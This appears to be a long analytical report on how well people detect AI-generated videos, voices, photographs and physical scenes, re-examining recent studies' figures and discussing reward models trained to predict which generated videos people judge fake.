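All of these deepfakes date from 2023 or earlier, and most changed only part of a real recording. Current generators can produce the whole scene. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on clips of one person speaking in public, made by seven recent video generators. They mixed these with clips from two datasets of older deepfakes, such as face swaps and altered lip movements. The volunteers watched five-second clips without sound and labelled each one real or fake.

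| Dataset | Fakes identified | Genuine clips identified | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 1.13 |
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.35 |

Shykula and colleagues' description of 52.6% as barely above chance is misleading because the figure covers only the fakes. Participants called 24% of DF26's genuine clips fake, and the paper's supplement explains that they would have called about the same share of synthetic clips fake if they couldn't tell the two apart. Average accuracy across genuine and fake clips was 64%, the same as for silent videos without subtitles in the 2021 experiment. The clips are too different for a close comparison, but moving pictures evidently still help people tell fake clips from genuine ones.

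How many fakes participants caught depended on the generator. They caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1. For one version of LTX 2.3, which continues a clip from the first frame of a real video, they caught 25.2%, so they in effect could not tell these fakes from genuine footage.

DF26 is almost the reverse of a transcript test because it measures detection from appearance, with little help from content. The clips have no sound, and the researchers generated the fakes from descriptions or first frames of the genuine clips, so the people and settings were similar.

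In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements of voices from 1,768 people in an online listening game with 138 speech systems. Participants caught 71.2% of the fakes overall, but only 61.3% of those from commercial products. Compared with a similar study in 2021, overall detection of fakes fell from 72.9% to 71.2%, and accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

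Müller and Choong interpret this as growing scepticism and say that listeners are no worse at hearing flaws. But scepticism alone should have raised the share of fakes that people caught, and that share did not rise. The d′ calculated from these figures fell from about 1.21 to 0.92, so listeners also became worse at telling real speech from fake. Part of the change may be due to the material, because the newer study used different recordings and far more speech systems than the 13 in the 2021 study. For commercial voices d′ is about 0.65, still above the 0 expected from guessing.

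Sound may no longer be more useful than picture. In *Real or Synthetic?*, Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had 36 observers compare real videos made by ordinary users with AI-generated ones. Observers were most accurate when they could see the video and least accurate when they had only the sound, whereas in Groh and colleagues' experiments people judged audio more accurately than silent video. The results may differ because the presidents' voices in the earlier experiments were familiar and the deepfakes used impersonators, while the picture was mostly real footage. In the newer clips the generator had to create all the movement, and eye tracking showed that unnatural movement of living things attracted attention. So which format helps most depends partly on what the forger found hardest to imitate.

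### If voice and picture stop helping

If generators remove the remaining flaws, people watching a speech will have little more evidence than people reading it. Accuracy should then fall towards the 57% or 58% seen with transcripts, if the words remain as informative as they were in these experiments.

A rough calculation shows that content contributes little until then. If two cues are independent and a judge combines them as well as possible, the squares of their d′ values add up. In the 2023 experiment, d′ was 1.32 for video with sound and 0.38 for transcripts, which leaves about 1.26 for sound and picture. An unbiased judge would be right about 74% of the time with sound and picture alone, and adding the words would raise this by only one percentage point. The words alone would raise accuracy from 50% to about 57%.

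Real viewers could do worse than readers if a convincing picture reassures them. Groh and colleagues tested this with 206 people in 2023, using genuine footage of the presidents with either the original voice or an actor's. Participants identified the voice correctly about 80% of the time, with or without the picture. They attributed 55% of the clips to an actor when they only listened and 45% when they also saw the picture, although half the voices were the actor's in both cases. The footage was always genuine, so it could not show whose voice it was, but it made people more likely to accept any voice as the president's.

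The words may also become less informative. Dolan (2026), in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*, reports that people in a study found AI-written debate answers more authentic and relevant than politicians' real answers. People can find an answer authentic without believing that a particular politician gave it. But if readers relied on the same impression to judge which answers were real, fakes would seem authentic more often than genuine answers, and readers would do worse than guessing.

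## AI-generated photographs and the implausible details people notice

A still photograph has no words or movement to judge, but any of the objects in it can be wrong. Psychologists studied how people react to misplaced objects long before AI could generate images. According to *Statistics of high-level scene context*, Irving Biederman and colleagues argued that a well-formed scene depends on five relations. Two are physical, because objects need something to rest on and cannot occupy the same space. The other three concern whether an object is likely to be in such a scene, whether it is in a likely position, and whether its size fits the objects around it.

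*Scene grammar shapes the way we interact with objects* contrasts a bar of soap hovering above a sink, which breaks a physical rule, with a football in a fridge, which is merely out of place. Both kinds of violation make people slower and less accurate at recognising objects, to a similar degree according to Biederman and colleagues. But they are very different as evidence about a photograph, because anyone can put a football in a fridge and photograph it, while photographing hovering soap takes a trick. Slower recognition shows that viewers register both oddities, but not that they would think either picture was fake.

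Kallmayer and Võ (2024), in *Anchor objects drive realism while diagnostic objects drive categorization*, studied synthetic scenes made by an older kind of generator. They found that how real a scene looked depended on its anchor objects, which help viewers predict what else is nearby and where, as a sink does for soap.

### Five categories of flaw

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, applied the five categories from their guide to much more evidence. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 visitors to a public website made 749,828 judgements of whether images were real or AI-generated. The main set had 149 real photographs and 450 images of people generated by Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Participants learned the right answer after each judgement.

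Participants identified 76% of the AI-generated images and 74% of the real photographs, which gives a d′ of about 1.35. These figures exclude 72 images, nearly all AI-generated, that participants classified correctly more than 90% of the time, so accuracy on the full set was higher.

Participants could also explain why they thought an image was AI-generated, and they left 34,675 comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, sorted these into themes, which the researchers matched to their categories. Separately, the researchers recorded the flaws they found in 218 harder images, where fewer than 80% of answers were correct.

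| Category | Example | Comments that mention it | Harder images that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | A woman with an abnormally long neck | 61% | 51.4% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin | 30% | 39.0% |
| Functional | A guitar with slack strings | 21% | 58.7% |
| Violations of physics | Shadows that fall in different directions | 15% | 9.2% |
| Sociocultural | Ukrainian servicemen in white shirts that are not part of the usual uniform | 4% | 5.5% |

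The functional category is broad and includes slack guitar strings, a woman holding a sandwich sideways, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, and garbled writing on a shirt. Many of these errors are artifacts in the sense that a flawless generator would not make them; it would tighten the guitar strings and separate the strap from the jacket. But noticing functional errors, like noticing other implausible content, requires knowledge of the world. A viewer needs to know something about guitars to notice that the strings are slack.

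Some sociocultural errors would remain however much rendering improved. Kamali and colleagues mention people in bathing suits at a funeral and a selfie with a bear. They also count public figures in unlikely settings as sociocultural errors, so the category covers part of what this report calls personal plausibility.

### What people mentioned and what they missed

The largest gap in the table is for functional errors, which were the most common flaw in the harder images but came up in only about a fifth of the comments. Anatomical errors, by contrast, were mentioned more often than their share of images would suggest.

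However, the two columns measure different things. The comments cover all the images, including easy ones in which a mangled hand may have been the obvious thing to mention, while the annotations cover only the harder ones. An image could also have several flaws, and a short comment might name only the worst. One of the language model's themes mixed anatomy with function, so the 21% may include comments about misplaced limbs. People probably did overlook functional errors more than anatomical ones, but the table cannot show by how much.

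Most of the AI-generated images showed things that people really do, because the researchers wrote prompts to produce scenes similar to those in real photographs. Only 12 of the 218 harder images (5.5%) contained a sociocultural error, so participants had few to notice. The 4% for sociocultural errors is not far below that share, so it isn't evidence that viewers ignore unlikely scenarios.

Some of the real photographs and their AI-generated counterparts showed uncommon activities, so the likelihood ratio of an unusual scenario was close to 1. This makes the experiment a good test of rendering and small details, but not of whether an unlikely scene indicates a fake.

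In *AI-Generated Images*, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) showed 52 AI-generated images to 100 people, who clicked on the places that looked artificial and explained why. The researchers labelled images "CONTEXT" if a viewer could infer from the content that AI had made them, for example because objects floated in the air. Viewers could identify the other images only by their visual artifacts.

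The explanations fell into twelve groups. Five were about visual quality, such as texture and lighting, and seven were about the realism of the content. Four of those seven matched the four kinds of plausibility: missing physics, implausible designs, atypical content, and well-known people behaving out of character. The other three were wrong anatomy, nonsense writing and a lack of imperfections, which other researchers might class as artifacts.

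All 52 images were fake, and the task was to find traces of AI, so the answers cannot show how often people would give the same reasons for real photographs.

### Why functional errors take longer to find

After a participant's first five images, Kamali and colleagues randomly limited how long each image stayed on the screen. With one second, participants correctly classified about 72% of both the AI-generated images and the photographs. With five seconds, they correctly classified about 77% of both. Longer viewing did not improve accuracy on photographs, but accuracy on AI-generated images rose to 82% at 20 seconds.

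Extra viewing time helped participants most with functional errors. After one second, they detected 55% of the images containing these errors, compared with 59% for anatomical errors and 60% for stylistic ones. With unlimited time, the researchers report that detection improved by 18% for functional errors and 11% for each of the others. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative gains, but either way the early gap almost or entirely disappeared.

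People miss functional errors partly because they look at people first, and Kamali and colleagues note that these errors often appear away from the main subject. In the study by Poletti and colleagues, when an image contained a person, participants selected the person about 70% of the time, mostly the face or hands. Functional errors can also take more specific knowledge to notice. Everyone is familiar with hands, but judging a tennis racket takes some familiarity with rackets. Participants correctly judged an image of three students with malformed fingers 84% of the time, but one with a lopsided racket and slack strings only 54% of the time.

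Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) found in *Can You Trust What You See?* that slower answers were less accurate. They let 136 people look for as long as they liked at pictures of the kind that customers send in with complaints, such as cracked screens and spoiled food. The fastest fifth of answers were 72% correct and the slowest fifth 61%, but participants probably spent longest on the pictures they found hardest. Kamali and colleagues set viewing times at random, so their result is better evidence that looking longer helps.

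Training may direct people's attention to function. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute lesson on the five categories and tested them on images from the 2024 collection. Mentions of anatomy fell from 58.4% to 43.5% of comments after the lesson, while mentions of function rose from 29.6% to 39.1%. One analyst wrote that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". But only 11 analysts commented both before and after the lesson, and the confidence intervals for these changes overlap.

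The lesson had a clearer effect on accuracy, which rose from 72% to 81%. Most of the gain came from photographs, where accuracy rose by 14 percentage points. The analysts raised fewer false alarms, perhaps because the lesson also showed real photographs with flaws such as compression marks. It is less clear that attention to how objects function caused the improvement, because the gain was largest for portraits, which contain few objects. The researchers suggest that the analysts had learned to notice waxy skin and similar stylistic flaws.

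### Images selected to fool people

For the large experiment, the researchers generated more than 3,000 images and kept the 450 that did not look AI-generated at first glance, so the set was not typical of the generators' output. To measure the effect of this curation, they took the prompts for 39 of the selected images and generated at least 11 more images from each. They added the resulting 482 uncurated images to the website.

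The selected images were harder to detect than 84% of the uncurated ones. In 35 of 39 cases, the selected image was harder to detect than the average image from the same prompt, and in 18 it was harder than any of the others. The advantage was 31 percentage points for images that participants had detected less than half the time, but 4 points for those they had detected more than 80% of the time. Chance would produce part of this difference, because a second attempt at an unusually convincing image will usually be less convincing, regardless of who chose the first.

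Kamali and colleagues conclude that the need for curation is a bottleneck for anyone who wants to produce convincing fakes in bulk. For someone who needs a single picture, it may not be much of an obstacle. Suppose a forger makes *n* images from one prompt and picks the most convincing. Any of those *n* images or one fresh image is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the fresh image wins with probability

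1/(*n* + 1)

In the experiment, fresh images won about 15% of the time, which corresponds to picking the best of five or six. The 18 wins against the best of about 12 fresh images suggest picking the best of roughly ten. These estimates are approximate because the researchers also revised their prompts as they went, but they suggest that a forger with a good eye could get a similar advantage in a few minutes.

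Curation also changes which flaws remain. The researchers rejected images with flaws they could see at a glance, and other people would have noticed many of those flaws too. A sixth finger is unlikely to pass such a check, but a lopsided racket may. Viewers therefore see fewer obvious errors and have to rely on those the researchers overlooked, which may help explain why functional errors were so common in the harder images.

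If a curator discards images of implausible scenes, viewers never see the content that would have made them suspicious. They then have an advantage only when they know something the curator doesn't. For example, a nurse might notice a mistake in a stethoscope that looked fine to the curator.

Images from the same prompt also tended to be similarly hard to detect, with a correlation of 0.53 in difficulty between the selected image and the average of the new ones. One easily detected picture came from a prompt for a Persian woman astronaut in a family photo with her husband and two toddlers, while a prompt for a faculty portrait of a blond American woman produced convincing pictures. The first scene is less common, which fits the suggestion that unusual scenes are harder for a generator to render. However, it also has more people in it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unusual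 content.

AI-generated photographs now need less curation to pass as real. Tan and colleagues made one image per prompt with each of six recent generators, without selecting among the results. Participants identified 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus as AI-generated, but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. By contrast, Pavão carefully curated the fakes in a study where participants scored 54% on real and AI-generated pictures together.

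Participants called 48.5% of the synthetic pictures synthetic, which Tan and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from chance. But participants called only 35.8% of the real pictures synthetic. Together these rates give a d′, a measure of how well participants told the two apart, of about 0.33, which is low but above zero.

### Scenes without people

Viewers cannot rely on anatomical errors to detect synthetic pictures that contain no people. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Half were photographs, and the other half were AI-generated, with five images from each of five generators.

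Participants classified 63.7% of all 50 pictures correctly, but the paper's summary wrongly gives this figure as the share of AI-generated images they identified. They identified about 17 of the 25 AI-generated images (68%) and just under 15 of the 25 real photographs (59%), so they called about 41% of the real photographs fake.

Detection rates varied widely between generators. Participants detected 87% of the images from Kolors but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. They called more than 29% of the real photographs fake, so the FLUX.1-dev images seemed more real to them than the real photographs did. The surer participants were about a FLUX.1-dev image, the more often they were wrong. However, the study used only five images from this generator, so one or two unusually convincing ones could have had a large effect, and the researchers had also curated the AI-generated images.

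In 511 usable comments on the AI-generated images, participants gave 576 separate reasons. A third of these concerned style, and 31% concerned what the researchers call semantics and logic, such as plants or furniture that made no sense. Physics and geometry accounted for about 14% each, and the remaining 8% were intuitions. Participants often mentioned the content of these pictures, which showed no people, but many of the odd plants may have been rendering errors.

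Participants gave different reasons for FLUX.1-dev. They complained that the street lanes looked too clean, that everything was perfectly aligned, or that the picture felt uncanny, and they rarely mentioned wrong shadows or reflections. Högemann and colleagues think people are moving from looking for specific errors to distrusting pictures that seem too perfect.

The evidence for this shift comes from comparing generators at one time, using 35 comments about five images. The complaint also combines a style cue, polished surfaces, with a content cue, the unlikely absence of clutter in a room. A flawless generator would still produce the same tidy room if prompted to.

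It is also unclear whether looking "too perfect" is a good reason to judge a picture fake. The real pictures came from Unsplash and Pixabay, free photo websites where people tend to upload attractive pictures. Participants wrongly judged two in five of these to be fake, and may have rejected some because they looked too good. The researchers analysed only the comments on AI-generated images, so readers cannot compare how often participants made this complaint about real and AI-generated pictures.

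### Real designs that look fake

*Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images* (de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 255 engineering students saw pairs of pictures of cars or buildings, one a real photograph and one AI-generated. Both the real and the AI-generated pictures included ordinary and futuristic designs. The students had five seconds to pick the AI-generated one and then learned whether they were right.

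| Real photograph | AI-generated image | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Futuristic | 91.3% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 75.8% |
| Futuristic | Futuristic | 70.6% |
| Futuristic | Ordinary | 55.4% |

Students were right about 73% of the time when the two designs were equally ordinary or equally futuristic. Their accuracy rose by 18 percentage points when only the fake showed a futuristic design, and fell by 18 points when only the real photograph did. Futuristic designs were equally common among fakes and real photographs in this set (a likelihood ratio of 1), so looking for them brought no overall benefit.

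The conditions used different pictures, so the size of the effect depends partly on which pictures the researchers chose. The futuristic fakes also tended to have higher contrast and more detailed textures, which may have made them easier to detect. That could partly explain the 91% accuracy, but not why accuracy fell so far when the real design was the futuristic one.

Only 79 of the 255 students mentioned unrealistic shapes or futuristic design when asked how they had decided. Lighting, reflections and shadows came up most often, with 135 mentions. As with the Pelosi videos, odd content may have made people more critical of the rendering.

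None of these cars and buildings was impossible, and a student who recognised one could be certain that it was real. Forty-six students mentioned using such knowledge. Students who didn't recognise a design could tell only that it was less typical than an ordinary one. Outside the laboratory, futuristic buildings may well be more common among AI-generated pictures than among photographs. If so, being suspicious of them would sometimes help people identify synthetic images, but it would also lead people to doubt an architect's real photograph of an unusual new building.

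Everyday objects can raise suspicion too. In the study by Tan and colleagues, one participant used social plausibility to correctly identify a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes as synthetic, because "nobody would plate it together with normal tomatoes". But participants also called 51.3% of real receipts synthetic, the highest false-alarm rate for any type of picture. They pointed to creases, warped paper and uneven text, which are all normal in a receipt that has been in someone's pocket.

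These participants distrusted receipts for being untidy, whereas some participants in the German study distrusted pictures for being too tidy. They were not much worse at telling real receipts from fake ones than at judging other objects, with a d′ of about 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for damaged electronics. The main difference was in response bias, as they leaned towards answering "fake" for receipts and "real" for electronics.

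## AI-generated videos of physical events

A video can look wrong even when each of its frames could pass as a photograph. A tennis ball may be green at the start of a clip and brown at the end, or a beer glass may slide along a table with nobody touching it. Viewers can notice these errors without special knowledge because they have spent their lives watching things roll, fall and break.

Physical errors in AI-generated videos can be hard to classify as either artifacts or implausible content. Suppose someone asks a generator for a video of a hand lowering a lit match into a glass of water, and the match keeps burning under the surface. The request was for an ordinary event, and a better generator would show the flame going out, so the burning match is an artifact. But a viewer can recognise the error only by knowing that water puts out a lit match.

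### How well people judged matched clips

Shi, Jiang and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested whether 40 adults could tell AI-generated videos from real ones, and tracked their eyes as they watched (*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, 2026). Half of the 40 real videos came from Physics-IQ, a collection of filmed physical events for testing video generators. The rest were stock footage of nature, wildlife, food and sports. The researchers used Google's Veo 3.1 to generate a counterpart to each video from a text description and a frame of the original, so the fakes showed similar events in a similar style. Every clip lasted five seconds, and no participant saw both versions of a scene.

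Participants first watched 20 clips as they would watch anything online, and described each in a sentence. They then watched 20 more, said whether each was AI-generated and, if they thought it was, explained why. Half the clips in each part were AI-generated. In the second part, participants were right 66.4% of the time, and 36 of the 40 participants scored above 50%.

Shi and colleagues give two error rates, 18.1% for AI-generated videos mistaken for real ones and 15.5% for the reverse. These add up to the total error rate of 33.6%, so they must be shares of all 800 judgements. Half of those judgements concerned each kind of video, which roughly doubles both rates:

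| | Called AI-generated | Called real |
|---|---|---|
| 400 judgements of AI-generated clips | 255 (64%) | 145 (36%) |
| 400 judgements of real clips | 124 (31%) | 276 (69%) |

Participants therefore missed more than a third of the fakes and judged almost a third of the real videos to be fake. According to one figure caption, however, real videos caused more of the errors, which contradicts the text. The contradiction remains in the journal version, *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes* (June 2026). If the caption is right, the two error rates are reversed and participants leaned slightly towards answering "fake" instead of "real". Sensitivity (d′) is about 0.85 either way.

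Accuracy was 70.8% for the physics scenes and 62.0% for the stock footage. This gap does not establish that people do better when a clip gives them some physics to check. Scores had a standard deviation of about 24 points in each set, and treating the sets as independent samples of 40 gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap from about −2 to 19 points. The sets also differ in ways other than physics. Professional stock footage is polished, and some participants distrusted videos that looked too perfect.

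### Where viewers looked

People looked at real and AI-generated clips in almost the same way. The only significant difference was that their pupils were larger for AI-generated clips during the detection task. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that brightness, which they did not control, could have caused this.

When participants mistook an AI-generated clip for a real one, their eyes stopped at significantly more points than when they recognised it as fake. Shi and colleagues conclude that gaze depends more on whether viewers think a video is authentic than on whether it is. They suggest that people keep scanning for anomalies until they give up and accept the clip as real.

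The journal title makes the stronger claim that perceived authenticity drives gaze. The experiment cannot establish this because participants gave their answers after the clip, so where they looked may have determined what they believed. In one clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. Participants who were fooled looked more at other parts of the picture. They may have missed the tennis ball and kept looking around because they had found nothing to focus on.

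Asking people to look for fakes also changed where they looked. In another clip, a burning stick bursts a balloon while one stick on a nearby rotating apparatus turns into two. When people were just watching, they looked mostly at the balloon and then at the scraps on the table. When they were trying to detect AI, they spread their attention more widely and looked more at the apparatus. Someone who sees this clip in a feed could easily miss the extra stick, which would be a good reason to doubt the video. However, every participant did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the general difference in eye movements.

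Eye movements are also hard to interpret without other evidence. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of such research, describes a study in which viewers looked at AI-generated subtitles for longer than professional ones but understood the material less well. Similarly, a viewer who stares at a tennis ball may have noticed a problem or may simply be interested in tennis.

### Checking the physics or trusting an impression

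After the experiment, participants described how they had tried to spot the fakes. Shi and colleagues put 25 participants in a "logic" group, who looked for events that did not match their understanding of the physical world. One wrote "Defy nature law of physics". They put the other 15 in an "intuition" group, who relied on a general impression and made comments such as "Everything looks too perfect".

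The logic group looked at more points, and their eyes made shorter jumps between them. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a more targeted search. But they compare only the groups' eye movements, not their accuracy, so the study doesn't show that checking the physics worked better. The eye movements don't show this either, because people who mistook a fake for a real video also tended to look at more points.

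The groups are also loosely defined. The researchers counted "artificial looking textures" as intuition, although it names a specific flaw in rendering. Participants also chose their own strategies, so even a difference in accuracy might have been due to the kind of person who thinks about physics rather than to the strategy itself. A better test would compare randomly chosen viewers who are told to check whether events are physically possible with viewers who receive no such advice. The researchers have released their data, so anyone could calculate the two groups' accuracy.

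### What untrained viewers and trained annotators notice

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) asked people directly about physics. It used 2,486 real videos, some filmed in the third person and others from the viewpoint of a cook cutting, pouring and washing. Five generators, including Veo 3.1 Fast and OpenAI's Sora 2, then continued each scene from its opening frame and a caption.

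In one part of the study, 16 untrained viewers saw a mixture of real and generated clips and judged whether each looked physically realistic. The researchers had chosen scenes whose generated versions contained clear physical errors. They measured performance with Youden's J:

J = share of real clips judged realistic − share of generated clips judged realistic

A J of 0 means viewers found both kinds equally realistic. When the two are equally common, as they were here, accuracy is (1 + J)/2.

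In the other part, 90 annotators with science or engineering degrees searched the generated videos for errors after six training sessions. They could play the videos in slow motion. Two annotators worked on each video independently, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements.

| | Third-person videos | First-person videos |
|---|---|---|
| J for untrained viewers, by generator | 25 to 37 points | 48 to 62 points |
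| Equivalent accuracy | 62% to 69% | 74% to 81% |
| Generated videos in which trained annotators found an error | 83.3% | 93.5% |

Zhang and colleagues write that untrained viewers reliably detect the errors. This overstates how well viewers did on the third-person videos, where they were wrong about a third of the time even though the researchers had selected the clips for their clear errors. For Veo 3.1 Fast, J was 35.5 points. The equivalent figure in the Cambridge study is 33 points (64% minus 31%). The two figures are close even though the Cambridge participants answered a different question about clips that nobody had selected for errors.

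Viewers were much better at detecting errors in first-person videos than in third-person ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that generators were trained on less first-person footage and handle a moving camera poorly. Objects often vanished or changed identity in first-person videos, while materials more often behaved wrongly in third-person ones. In one third-person clip, a piece of ice sprays water for no reason and grows as it melts. Viewers also found errors easier to detect when events happened fast.

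The annotators examined only generated videos. Someone who watches a real video in slow motion, expecting mistakes, might mark a few too.

The real clips in the viewers' test were also unusually plausible. Zhang and colleagues note that real footage can look physically impossible, for example when someone plays it backwards and water turns back into ice. They removed reversed clips from their collection, which makes sense for a test of generators. But these are genuine videos that would cause false alarms, so physical errors may be a weaker sign of a fake online than they were in this test.

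### Teaching a model to predict what people notice

Developers of video generators also want to find physical errors so they can fix them. Having people watch every clip is slow, and general-purpose AI models were poor substitutes for human viewers in the *Physion-Eval* tests, where the best of ten reached a J of only 19 points on third-person videos and 10 on first-person ones. Developers can instead train a model specifically to predict what people will object to.

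*Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents DeeptraceReward, a dataset of 3,318 realistic clips from seven generators, annotated by people. The dataset includes only videos with movement because people often cannot tell that a still scene is fake. Annotators went through the clips frame by frame and made 4,334 marks where something looked fake. For each mark, they drew a box around the problem, recorded when it started and ended, and usually wrote an explanation.

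The common complaints fell into nine categories, and many of them concerned physical plausibility. Objects vanished, split in two, merged with each other or moved by themselves, and balls curved in mid-air for no reason. Another complaint, sudden blurring, is more clearly a rendering flaw. For 6% of the videos, the annotators could not tell whether the footage was AI-generated.

Fu and colleagues then trained a video model with 7 billion parameters on about 2,650 of these clips and as many real ones. For each video the model had to answer "real" or "fake". If it answered "fake", it also had to give the location of the fault, its starting time and the reason. The researchers tested it on clips it had not seen, and combined four results into one score:

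overall = (accuracy + explanation + overlap + (100 − timing error)) / 4

The explanation score is another model's rating of how well the stated reason matches the annotator's. The overlap score is the area shared by the predicted and human-drawn boxes, divided by the total area they cover. The trained model scored 70.2 overall, with 99.4 for accuracy, 70.6 for explanation, 32.6 for overlap and 21.9 for timing error. OpenAI's GPT-5, without this training, scored 35.5 overall.

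More than half of that gap in overall score comes from timing. GPT-5 and most of the other untrained models had the worst possible timing error, 100, so the overall score exaggerates how much worse they were at identifying what was wrong. GPT-5 still classified 90.7% of the videos correctly.

The trained model's 99.4% also warrants some caution, because the real videos came from a separate dataset and had a lower average resolution. The model may have learned to recognise a video's source as well as its flaws. It did just as well (99.6%) when the researchers removed the explanations and times from its training. The explanation and overlap scores are therefore better evidence that it learned what people object to, and by those measures it imitates the annotators only partly.

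Ying, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WBENCH*, trained a simpler scorer as part of a benchmark for generators that respond to a user's commands. Three experts rated each of about 6,000 generated videos from 1 to 5 for how well its appearance and motion fitted common sense and physics. A model then learned to predict the average rating. It assigns probabilities to five words, from which the researchers calculate

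score = 5·P(Perfect) + 4·P(Good) + 3·P(Fair) + 2·P(Poor) + 1·P(Bad)

A video gets 3.5 if the model assigns equal probability to "Good" and "Fair". The scores correlated at 0.92 with the experts' ratings, although Ying and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated this on videos that were not used in training. The scorer gives only one number, so a developer cannot tell from it whether the problem was, for example, a melting kettle or a third arm.

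### From scoring clips to training generators

Developers could use a scorer like either of these to train a generator through reinforcement learning. The generator would make several clips from the same prompt, the scorer would rate them, and training would make the generator more likely to produce clips like the highest-rated ones. After many rounds, the generator should make fewer of the errors that the scorer can recognise.

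Neither team reports training a video generator with its model. Fu and colleagues call theirs a reward model but leave this training to future work. They also warn that someone could misuse the dataset to make more deceptive videos. Ying and colleagues used their scorer to compare 20 existing generators. Researchers have built models that predict people's objections to some extent, but these two projects provide no evidence that a generator trained on such predictions would fool more people.

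If a scorer recognises real videos partly by their resolution or compression, a generator could raise its score by imitating those properties, even if balls in its videos still curved in mid-air. Scorers can also go out of date. According to *VideoRealBench* (2026), which evaluates generated videos of people, existing evaluators learned from low-quality videos and annotations, and their ratings do not match human preferences well. Most of the marks in DeeptraceReward are on videos from Pika 1.5 and Kling 1.0, both released in 2024, and newer generators may make different mistakes.

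A convincing test would compare two versions of one generator that differ only in whether the scorer was used in training. New viewers would judge clips from both, mixed with real videos. If d′ were lower for the version trained with the scorer, that training would have made its videos harder to tell from real ones. A better score from the scorer would not be enough to show this, because the generator would have been trained to improve that score.

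### Errors that nobody marks

Even if the training works, it may leave errors that annotators tend to overlook, because correcting them brings little benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annotators mark 90% of vanishing objects but only 5% of slow colour changes. Eliminating 100 vanishing objects would then avoid 90 marks on average, while eliminating 100 colour changes would avoid only five. If training can correct only some errors, it will favour correcting vanishing objects, and slow colour changes such as the tennis ball turning brown may remain.

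A generator might replace an error that people notice with one they miss. If annotators usually mark an object that disappears at once but not one that fades slowly, learning to fade objects out would improve the generator's score almost as much as learning to keep them. Imitating the annotators more accurately would not solve this, because a perfect imitation would miss the same errors. People who curate still images by eye have a similar problem, and developers who train language models on human approval may have it too.

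Some overlooked errors could still disappear as a side effect. For instance, a generator that gets better at tracking objects might stop making them vanish or change colour. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

The remaining errors would probably be of little use to viewers. Brison, Daiboo and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *FakeParts*. They tested more than 60 people on videos that were real except for a limited change, such as a removed object. Detection was lower than for fully generated videos, by over 30% in one part of the paper and over 40% in another. A generated video whose only error is a small one in the background might be similarly hard to detect.

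How much physical evidence a generator leaves depends largely on who marks the errors it learns to avoid. Fu and colleagues' annotators searched frame by frame, so they presumably found many errors that someone watching at normal speed would miss. A generator that learned to avoid all of those errors would leave ordinary viewers with very little physical evidence. Careful measurement might still reveal some errors, and some tests of generators, including Physics-IQ, measure how objects move instead of relying on people's opinions. Zhang and colleagues note that this approach does not extend to fluids or fire, where there is no single object to follow.

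## Genuine recordings mistaken for AI on r/RealOrAI

Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI post images, videos and sound recordings and argue about whether AI made them. Elmas (2026) analysed a year of these arguments in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*. More than half of the items with a verified answer were genuine, so the study shows how often people reject real recordings as well as how often they catch fakes.

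### How posts get a verified answer

Members mark each post as a request for help if they do not know whether the item is real, or as a guessing game if they know the answer and want to see whether others can work it out. Twelve hours later, a bot publishes a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the comments lean towards "AI". In a guessing game, it also privately messages the submitter to ask for the answer, then posts it. The rules forbid spoilers in the comments.

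Members started 898 guessing games from the bot's launch in May 2025 to April 2026. Elmas could use 285 of them, because the rest lacked an answer from the submitter or enough comments for a score. A score above 0.5 counted as a verdict of "AI".

Elmas had to rely on the submitters for the correct answers. The items are also probably harder to judge than what people usually see online, since a member who wants to fool the others may pick a genuine photograph that looks impossible or an AI image that looks ordinary. Implausible content could therefore be more common among the genuine items here than among the fakes.

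### A leaning towards "AI"

| | Called AI | Called real |
|---|---|---|
| 119 AI-generated items | 95 (80%) | 24 (20%) |
| 166 genuine items | 55 (33%) | 111 (67%) |

The community was right about 72.3% of the items. Its sensitivity, or ability to tell fakes from genuine items, was

d′ = z(95/119) − z(55/166) = 0.835 − (−0.436) ≈ 1.27

The community's response bias was about −0.20, a leaning towards "AI". An unbiased judge with the same d′ would have made each kind of mistake about 26% of the time and been right about 74% of the time. The bias therefore lowered the community's accuracy only slightly, but it led the community to miss fewer fakes and reject more genuine items.

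Elmas reports that members leaned toward calling posts fake, with 2.3 false alarms for every missed fake. The ratio is partly due to there being more genuine items than fakes, and with equal numbers it would be about 1.6. False alarms occurred in every medium with enough posts to count. Members mistook 34 of 105 real photographs, 8 of 23 real videos and 5 of 23 pieces of human-made digital art for AI.

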